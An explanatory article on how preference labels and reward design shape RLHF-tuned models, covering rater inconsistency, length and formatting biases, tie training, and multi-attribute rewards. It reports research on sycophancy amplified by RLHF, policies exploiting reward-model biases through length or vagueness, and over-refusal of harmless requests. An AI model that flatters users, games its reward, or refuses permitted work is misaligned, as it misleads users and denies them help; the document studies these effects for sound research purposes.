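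In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages don't show how common either problem is in preference data generally, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent.

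In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

Raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than less consistent raters did. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If a developer screened raters this way and used their verdicts to decide what a model should refuse, the model could end up refusing more. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 may also look consistent only because their scores have little room to vary.

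Inattention could explain some of these results, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Another objection is that a reward model could absorb the errors if it modeled noise better. The researchers answer that a non-attitude contains no preference to recover, while a constructed preference is informative if one knows which considerations were prominent. They acknowledge that most judgments between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect stable preferences.

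Experiments with comparisons support the same conclusion. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these trials. One had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some participants may have noticed the switch without reporting it, and others may have had a reason for their choice but forgotten which answer they chose. Still, the result casts doubt on whether written justifications show why a rater made a choice.

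Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. For one model, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, at which point the labels carry no information about quality. Unreliable labels might therefore strengthen a length bias even if no rater prefers long answers.

Raters don't always read everything they judge. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, so that people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. The 300 participants tended to skip the later parts of answers and returned to the user's prompt in only about a quarter of trials. The last paragraphs of a long answer may therefore make it look thorough even if no one has checked them.

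### How far clearer wording can help

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad words with concrete criteria and examples. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. The researchers also suggest telling raters how to weigh criteria, for example by putting accuracy above fluency, and letting them answer "unsure". To find unreliable raters, developers can show them 5 to 8% of items a second time, after at least 20 others. Repeating 5% would cost $250 on a $5,000 project with 10,000 judgments. Repetition can't detect a rater who consistently misreads a criterion, and the researchers leave open whether screening raters improves the reward model.

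Clearer wording makes model raters more consistent. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had several language models judge whether 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations complied with written rules. The models agreed significantly more when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, and also when they added instructions for interpreting the rules, similar to the conventions courts use to read statutes. This agreement doesn't prove that the models understood the rules as intended, and the experiment did not test human raters.

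Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that no wording can remove discretion entirely. A general principle leaves open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight to give it against others. A developer can add rules about these questions, but those rules are also general and need interpreting. Nicholas Caputo makes a similar point about law in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), and proposes adding human decisions on example cases to the written principles, as courts use precedents.

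The argument shows that raters always have some discretion, but not how much. A limit of 100 words leaves a rater far less to interpret than "be concise" does. Razeghi proposes recording why a rater put one principle above another, so that others can review the decision. Wu's experiment suggests caution about reasons that raters write after choosing, and Wu recommends procedures that make raters state their criteria before they choose.

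More precise wording can also move discretion elsewhere. Buyl and colleagues warn that making principles more specific may reduce conflict but increase indifference. In their example, the rater chooses between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". Suppose the user has had a headache for an hour. If the developer narrows "refer to experts" to symptoms that last more than a week, that principle no longer applies, and the rater chooses the aspirin because it is more helpful. This removes a reason to reward an unnecessary referral. Now suppose the developer also replaces "be helpful" with a check that the answer names a suitable remedy. An answer that recommends aspirin in one line and another that takes four paragraphs both pass, so the rater is free to choose the longer one because it looks more thorough.

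A developer can write a rule for cases where two answers seem equally good, such as preferring the shorter one. That rule would wrongly reward brevity whenever a rater overlooked something useful in the longer answer. The developer can also let raters declare a tie and keep it in the training data, which OpenAI's researchers did not do for InstructGPT. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that is trained on ties to keep the two answers' scores within half a point of each other, even if one answer is much longer.

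## What the reward model learns from the labels

Developers train a reward model on answers and labels, not on the rubric. If raters break ties by picking the longer answer, the model's scores will include a bonus for length even when the rubric never mentions length.

### A worked example with ties

Suppose a rubric asks only which answer is more correct, and the rating software has no button for a tie. In 60% of pairs, raters see no difference in correctness, and they pick the longer answer 65% of the time. In the other 40%, one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Raters always pick the correct one, which is the longer of the two half the time. The overall win rate of the longer answer is

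0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.59

or 59%. This is a realistic figure: Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier measurements of 56% to 63% across open preference datasets.

A reward model fitted to these labels might give one bonus for being correct and another for being longer. When two answers are equally correct, only the length bonus separates their scores. To match the longer answer's 65% win rate in these pairs, the Bradley-Terry model needs a length bonus of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Pairs with one correct and one wrong answer barely limit this bonus, because the correctness bonus can grow until the correct answer wins at any length. A developer who looked only at the overall win rate of 59% would estimate the length bonus at ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, which is about two-fifths too low.

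The result doesn't require raters to be perfect. If they picked the correct answer 90% of the time instead of always, the best-fitting length bonus would be about 0.50.

Next, suppose the software has a tie button and raters use it for the 60%. The developer can enter each tie into training as half a win for each answer. For a tie with a score gap of m, the loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest when m is zero. The fitted length bonus is then zero too. Raters may like long answers as much as before, but the software no longer makes them use that taste to produce a label.

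Discarding the ties would also remove the bonus here, but only because the correct answer is longer exactly half the time. Suppose it is longer in 60% of the decided pairs, and the reward model cannot detect correctness. Trained without the ties, the model learns a length bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Including the ties lowers the longer answer's overall win rate to 54% and the bonus to about 0.16.

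Raters declare fewer ties than in this example. In Chatbot Arena, where users can call a draw, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. *TODO* (2024) reports that 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, have identical quality scores. These are ties on overall quality, and ties on a single criterion such as correctness may be more common. When the software forces a choice, the labels don't show which pairs raters would have called ties.

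### Why more labels do not help

Collecting ten times as many pairs in the worked example would only make the estimate of the 0.62 bonus more precise. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyze DPO with a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of features, some of which determine an answer's quality while others are spurious.

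For each pair, let q be the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and let s be the same difference in a spurious feature such as length. E[ ] stands for the average over all pairs. With one feature of each kind, and as long as the score gaps stay small, the spurious feature ends up with a weight in the score of

2 × (E[q²] E[s] − E[qs] E[q]) / (E[q²] E[s²] − E[qs]²)

The weight can differ from zero for two reasons. The first is a mean bias, where chosen answers have more of the feature on average. If being longer counts as +1 and being shorter as −1, E[s] in the worked example is 0.59 − 0.41, or 0.18. Training starts to reward length at the very first step. (The formula gives a final weight of 0.36 instead of 0.62, because the score gaps don't stay small once correct answers pull far ahead.)

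The second reason, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, can apply even when the feature is equally common among chosen and rejected answers. Suppose answers with bulleted lists win exactly half their comparisons, although their content is usually weaker. The fitted model can match that win rate only if lists have a positive weight that offsets the weaker content. In the formula, E[s] is zero but E[qs] is negative, so the weight is positive. A developer who checked only whether answers with lists won more than half their comparisons would miss this.

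Giving weight to a spurious feature, such as length, does little harm while the feature keeps its usual relation to quality. If long answers are mostly better in training and in use, a reward model that favors length will often pick the better answer. Errors appear when that relation changes, and tuning can change it by producing answers that are long without being better.

Moya and colleagues propose tie training: adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and labelling the winner at random. Quality doesn't differ within these pairs, so they leave the weight on quality largely alone while pushing the spurious weight towards zero. Under simplifying assumptions, the spurious weight shrinks to at most

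αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and the features vary five times as much in them, at most 37.5% of the weight remains.

The researchers tested this on a language model with invented choices between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not, but they correlated with quality in the training data. A model trained with ordinary DPO chose the better hotel 92.3% of the time on data similar to the training data, 74.0% when the researchers removed the misleading correlation, and 64.2% when they reversed it. With ties added, accuracy was 92.4%, 82.9% and 86.7%.

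The researchers knew in advance which hotel features were spurious, so they could build ties to match. With real answers, a rater has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and one who overlooks a subtle error will call a tie where there is none. In a discussion of their post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers agree that the method can't exceed the best judgment of quality they have. But it can reduce the weight on whatever looks good to a hasty rater if more careful raters decide which answers tie. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also points out that random labels don't cancel a skew in the ordinary pairs. They only weaken its effect, as in the fall from 0.41 to 0.16 above.

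In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and that its effect grows with the gap between the two scores. They select ties with large gaps, or ties they estimate will reduce the spurious weight most, and get reductions comparable to random selection with fewer ties. A developer who can afford only a little careful rating could therefore start with pairs that may be equally good but that the reward model scores far apart.

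### Finding preferences without guessing them first

The hotel experiment started from known features, but a developer with a real dataset may not know what to look for. Movva and colleagues built a method that finds features in preference data automatically, and applied it to seven datasets. In four steps, the method identifies measurable preferences and then expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer raters chose.

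1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, which leaves a representation of how the two differ.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few features. It learns 32 features per dataset and uses about four for any one pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.
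3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes in words what separates the answers. A smaller version of GPT-5 then applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to raters' choices, controlling for the difference in word count. The researchers report the result as the change in an answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature, at a given length.

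The first three steps don't use the labels, so before paying any raters, a developer can run them to check whether the answers differ in the qualities the rubric covers.

The features predict choices fairly well. Their average AUC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.672, against 0.766 for reward models trained on the same data. They capture about two-thirds of what a reward model gains over chance, with a share of 93% in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF. As a further check, the researchers compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the response pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

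The table gives some of the largest effects. The last column is the share of pairs in which the feature occurs.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Frames things cautiously, without commitment | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
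| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
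| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |

Before the analysis, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. The results therefore describe pairs where correctness is least likely to decide the choice, and they may overstate how much style matters in a dataset that keeps the removed questions.

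### The same instruction, different preferences

PRISM and Community Alignment shared an instruction but generated their answers differently, and their raters' preferences also differed. The largest effects in PRISM concern whether an answer engages with the topic. On abortion, for example, giving substantive information raised the win rate by 11 points. In Community Alignment, the effects mostly concern what the answer recommends and how it is laid out. A reward model would learn to mark down evasive answers if trained on PRISM, and sustainability if trained on Community Alignment.

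The sustainability effect shows how this can go wrong. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. The prompt for diverse values had probably introduced the topic where it didn't belong. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Raters had good reason to reject those answers, but a reward model may learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

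A dataset's answers can introduce shortcuts in other ways. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined DPO on answers from particular pairs of models. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, length alone was enough to tell the two models' answers apart. In other pairs, formatting such as bold type was enough. The researchers did not vary these features during training, so they haven't shown that the shortcuts caused the poor results.

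A single effect can also hide disagreement among raters. In Community Alignment, answers lose 48 points for using prose instead of lists, a larger drop than for any other feature, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters prefer prose.

### Opposite labels for refusals

A reward model would learn to score refusals lower from Chatbot Arena but higher from HH-RLHF. Refusals lose 31 points in Chatbot Arena, while in HH-RLHF the answer that engages with a violent or illegal request loses 14. Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked about harm for part of HH-RLHF, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and raters, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the instructions. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory labels for similar answers.

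Arena users vote against proper refusals as well as needless ones. The researchers found that the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest mostly contained a proper refusal of a toxic request and an answer that complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. A reward model trained on these labels would discourage both needless and necessary refusals.

The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, and trained a new reward model on the changed labels. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing scores 25%). Accuracy on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

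The original model did far worse than guessing on the safety items, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Relabelling a small set of pairs reversed that preference, though the new model still got more than half of the items wrong. Swapping labels goes further than removing a bias, because it teaches the model to favour refusals in those pairs. A developer would need to check separately that the new model doesn't favour refusals of harmless requests.

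This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the regressions because it shows that labels on a particular group of pairs change what the reward model prefers. The effects in the table are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the features influenced raters. For example, users might have rejected Arena's cautious answers because they were unhelpful, not because of the cautious wording. The reward model can learn either association, since both predict the same labels.

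### How optimization enlarges a small skew

Tuning can greatly amplify the effect of a modest bonus. With the length bonus of 0.62 and a weak drift penalty (β = 0.2), a policy that starts out writing long and short answers equally often would end up writing long ones about 96% of the time, although raters chose them only 65% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for the change in any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used here, the share of answers with the behaviour changes by

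p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share in the starting policy, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among answers with the behaviour, m₀ is the same average among answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting policy never shows the behaviour, p is zero and this kind of tuning can't introduce it.

Weak optimization shifts a policy towards the kind of answer with the higher average score, but as optimization gets stronger, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few exceptional answers can determine the shift. A reward model could therefore score concise answers higher on average and still make a policy's answers longer under strong optimization, if its very highest scores went to long answers.

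Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N, which means generating N answers and returning the one with the highest score. If the reward model gives long answers a bonus, and the candidates differ only in length, with each equally likely to be long or short, best-of-4 returns a short answer only when all four are short. This happens one time in 16. The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because best-of-N uses only the ranking.

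Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The experiment didn't cover length or refusal, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that a reward model scores higher or lower than the alternative.

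In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three tasks and tracked the policies' answers. They saw several stylistic habits grow during tuning.

- **Lists:** On HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in a list format. After tuning, the share reached roughly 50% with three of five reward models.
- **Long summaries:** In a dataset of Reddit summaries, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The tuned policy's summaries were about twice as long as before, and copied longer stretches of the original.
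- **Short summaries:** On news articles, a reward model scored whether the summary was consistent with the source. The policy's summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

The criteria used to reward answers can make them longer or shorter. A rubric that scores only factual consistency could lead to short, vague answers, even if the raters don't prefer brevity.

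The result for lists is the most surprising, because the labels contained no overall preference for them. One possible cause is correlation leakage, if answers with lists had weaker content but won as often as others. Another, suggested by the researchers, is that tuning leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the training data, for which the reward models' scores are unreliable. In either case, a small scoring error would be enough to make lists much more common. If the starting policy used lists 8% of the time and β were 0.1, a score gap of 0.24 in favour of lists would raise their share to 50%. Raters with a preference of that size would choose the list only 56% of the time, and a preference that small is easy to miss in noisy data.

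Combining several reward models only partly helps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On the two tasks with human preferences, the standard deviation of their accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers was less than one percentage point. But when used to pick the best of 16 new answers, reward models built on separately pretrained language models selected different answers more than half the time. Averaging the scores of five such models reduced the effect of individual models' errors. In best-of-N tests on the Reddit summaries, answers chosen by the average score beat the untuned policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

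But averaging didn't stop the growth of lists or the change in summary length, because the reward models shared those errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically that as more reward models are averaged, their independent errors cancel and the policy converges on whatever bias they share. If every reward model learns from the same labels, they all pick up any habit that most raters share.

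Something similar happened in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a growing number of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the company's models' metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where one of the rewards unintentionally favoured such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the metaphors to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March and removed the reward. No failed test or sudden jump in its training measurements had pointed to the cause. A gradual increase in length or caution could be harder to notice than goblins, because it could pass for an improvement.

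## Scoring dimensions separately and combining them

A slow drift towards longer or more cautious answers is easier to trace if the reward model scores correctness, safety, tone and verbosity separately. A single verdict hides how the rater balanced competing principles, as Buyl and colleagues point out. Separate scores move that balancing to the developer, who has to merge them into one number before tuning. The usual method is a weighted sum:

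R(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + wₖsₖ(x, y)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the scores of answer y to prompt x on k dimensions, and w₁ to wₖ are weights that the developer chooses or fits to data. The weights determine how much a warmer tone can make up for lower accuracy, so they are effectively part of the rubric, even though raters don't see them and the rating guide doesn't list them.

### Two answers that change places

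*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which raters score every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. One example in the rating guide is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The two answers are "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The table shows the guide's scores for both answers and the weights NVIDIA published for a reward model built on Llama 3 70B.

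| Attribute | Weight | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | | 7.6 | 6.7 |

The one-word answer wins. If the verbosity weight were +0.4 instead of −0.4, the full sentence would win by 8.3 to 7.6 with the same ratings. Any verbosity weight above 0.05 makes the full sentence win, although its helpfulness rating in the guide is lower.

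The result is this close because of the weight on complexity. Raters score complexity by how sophisticated the language is, and the guide doesn't tell them that sophisticated language is better. But with a weight of 0.55, one step up in sophistication adds almost as much to the combined score as one step up in helpfulness. A developer who looked for the source of a fluency bias only in the raters' instructions could miss it, because it comes from the weight.

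### HelpSteer's five attributes

NVIDIA began scoring attributes separately partly to guard against length bias. For its first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters scored 37,120 answers, with one rater per answer. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, with several per answer. For each attribute, the table gives the meaning of the top score, the correlation with helpfulness, and how well the HelpSteer2 raters agreed after NVIDIA had filtered the data (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

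| Attribute | What a score of 4 means | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fully in the spirit of the request | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | Clear, consistent and easy to follow | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
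| Complexity | Language that only an expert would write | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | Particularly long or detailed for what the user asked | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The HelpSteer2 raters distinguished verbosity from helpfulness, but their scores for correctness and helpfulness are almost interchangeable. The overlap was already large in the first HelpSteer dataset, where correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their 0.8525 correlation). Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises that only to 73.0%.

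Some of the overlap comes from the definitions, because missing information lowers both correctness and helpfulness. NVIDIA attributes the increase in HelpSteer2 to better models, reasoning that when nearly every answer is fluent, factual accuracy determines which ones are helpful. But the same person gives all five scores, so a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an answer influences every score, would produce the same pattern. A developer could check for this by having different people score correctness and helpfulness.

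Whatever the cause, the overlap makes the individual weights hard to interpret. If two scores nearly always rise and fall together, swapping weights of 0.65 and 0.8 between them barely changes the ranking.

A negative weight on verbosity penalizes both repetition and "rich and insightful detail", because under NVIDIA's guide raters give a 4 for extra length from either. The weight also always favours the tersest grade, so only the helpfulness and correctness scores can offset the penalty on a long answer that needs its length. Under Apple's guide, raters mark down answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. Reproducing that with a weighted sum would take two dimensions, one for each fault.

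NVIDIA has used the verbosity score in several ways. In 2023 it treated detail as part of helpfulness and by default instructed its tuned models to aim for a verbosity of 4. In 2024, with a rating guide based largely on the earlier one, it found that aiming for 2 worked better. It weighted verbosity at −0.4 when scoring answers on the original RewardBench, and at −0.33 for a larger reward model. For reinforcement learning and one round of DPO, it left out verbosity and complexity and kept the other three weights.

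NVIDIA searched for the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, then reported its results on the same test. The weights therefore reflect the benchmark's labels more than any decision about what users need, and the 70B model's reported accuracy of 88.8% may be somewhat inflated.

Tuning with the three remaining attributes did not make answers longer. They averaged 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning and 1,497 after. This is encouraging, but the run lasted only 64 steps, and NVIDIA did not compare it with a run that used an ordinary reward model trained on the same answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56 even though correctness had the largest weight. NVIDIA suspects the score fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

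### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters much narrower questions. They wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can search the web. In one task, a rater saw a single rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. DeepMind trained a rule model on the judgments about rule-breaking and preference models on the choices between replies.

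To test the value of specific rules, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every harm rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. Agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule, but 0.37 on the general one. A model trained to check each rule separately also predicted violations better than one trained to give a single overall safety verdict, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.77. With half the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69.

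This is good evidence that raters can apply narrow rules more consistently than a broad one. It is weaker evidence that they judge each rule independently, because each rater in this experiment judged up to five rules per conversation, and a bad impression from one rule could affect their judgment of the next. DeepMind's usual procedure avoids this problem by showing a rater only one rule.

Narrow questions can miss some harms. When raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered. Splitting the work also meant that many of the people choosing the best reply had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke a rule. When DeepMind tuned a model on preferences alone, people liked its replies more but it broke more rules.

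In reinforcement learning, DeepMind put the preference score and the rule score on a common scale and added them. The rule score was a plain average over all the rules. To choose among several finished replies, DeepMind instead used a geometric mean, which multiplies the rule scores and takes a root, so a single violation lowers the result more. For example, if the rule model assigns a 1% probability that the chatbot kept one of 23 rules and 100% that it kept each of the others, the plain average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82.

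The balance between the two scores also affects refusals. As Glaese and colleagues note, a chatbot that always replied "I can't answer that" would be perfectly harmless. Such replies lose points only on the preference score. The sum also included a separate length term that rewarded conciseness automatically, without depending on raters.

### Separate models for help and harm

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of safety. It used only the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used only the helpfulness score.

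If the tagged prompts had included the question about killing a Linux process, the safety model alone would have scored both answers, and the polite refusal could have scored higher, with no penalty for being useless. Meta reported that its tuned models refused some harmless requests, and did so more often as Meta added safety data to the training mix. Since Meta varied the amount of data and not the rule, the result doesn't show how much the rule contributed to these refusals.

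PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking University dataset, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety on the same pair of answers. To produce such labels, raters in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, the detailed reply should rank higher for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. Anthropic also had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but on different conversations. Having both labels on the same pair lets a developer find cases where helpfulness and safety conflict.

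The raters seem to have judged helpfulness and safety separately. *BeaverTails* (2023), which applied a similar method to Alpaca-7B, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label. If raters had also marked harmful answers down for helpfulness, the two would probably be correlated. However, opposite tendencies on different kinds of request could cancel out in the overall correlation.

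Dai and colleagues train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful answers. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers use the safe-or-unsafe labels to supply one. For each answer they add the term

−log σ(s × C(y, x))

to the loss, where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Training then pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The policy is tuned to maximize the average of R on the condition that

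average of C(y, x) + d ≤ 0

where d is a number that sets how strict the limit is. To enforce the limit, the researchers subtract λ times the left-hand side from the average reward. They raise λ during training when the average cost is over the limit and lower it, never below zero, when the cost is under it. λ works like the weight on safety in a weighted sum, but it changes during training, and the developer chooses the limit instead of the weight.

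This could reduce over-refusal, because a policy well within the limit soon gains nothing from further caution. But if the policy is close to the limit, λ stays above zero and applies to every answer, including answers to harmless requests. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so a policy could offset an occasional harmful answer with many very cautious ones. For example, if d is zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 satisfy the limit, because their average cost is −0.4.

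Human evaluators rated Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training, and Dai and colleagues report that the changing λ balanced the two aims better than a fixed ratio. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the method lacks a formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

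### A reward built from a constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used far more dimensions. They had a language model turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, into 329 rubric items, each with a definition and a scale. They used 89 of these, mostly items on which the candidate answers differed. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored the answers on each item. Each model also ranked the same answers after receiving the full constitution. For each model, the researchers then used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to fit the 89 item weights that best predicted its rankings.

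The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A policy tuned against Gemma's reward would therefore have been rewarded for shifting its judgment towards the user's opinion. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned the same preference, but the developer would have had no weight to inspect.

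A positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favoured answers because they were sycophantic. The 89 items overlap, so the weight could also come from correlation leakage, where one item's weight compensates for another's. Gemma also supplied both the item scores and the rankings, so a mistake in how it interprets answers could affect both.

In the researchers' first version of the sycophancy item, the grader looked for features such as praise, which may be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer, and checks whether the judgment has changed. A rubric that scores warmth of tone has a similar problem to the first version, because a warm answer may not be honest.

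To correct the reward, the researchers added a penalty for sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and trained the models on those answers. They then had the models rate pieces of work that the user claimed to like or dislike. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, even for written arguments, which the training had not included. Some of the gap remained, partly because of errors in the grading.

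They also refitted the weights so that desirable items could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, leaving two items on political argument unconstrained. The rankings still affected how much each item counted. The main results were similar to those with unconstrained weights. For Gemma, the constraint prevents the reward from favoring sycophancy, but the weight can still be zero, which would not discourage it. A separate penalty reduced the gap under the constrained reward as well.

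In a test of gender bias, the researchers altered preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became biased, while those trained with the item-based rewards changed little, with or without the constraint. The items could record that a model treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured, so the reward could not directly encode the stereotype.

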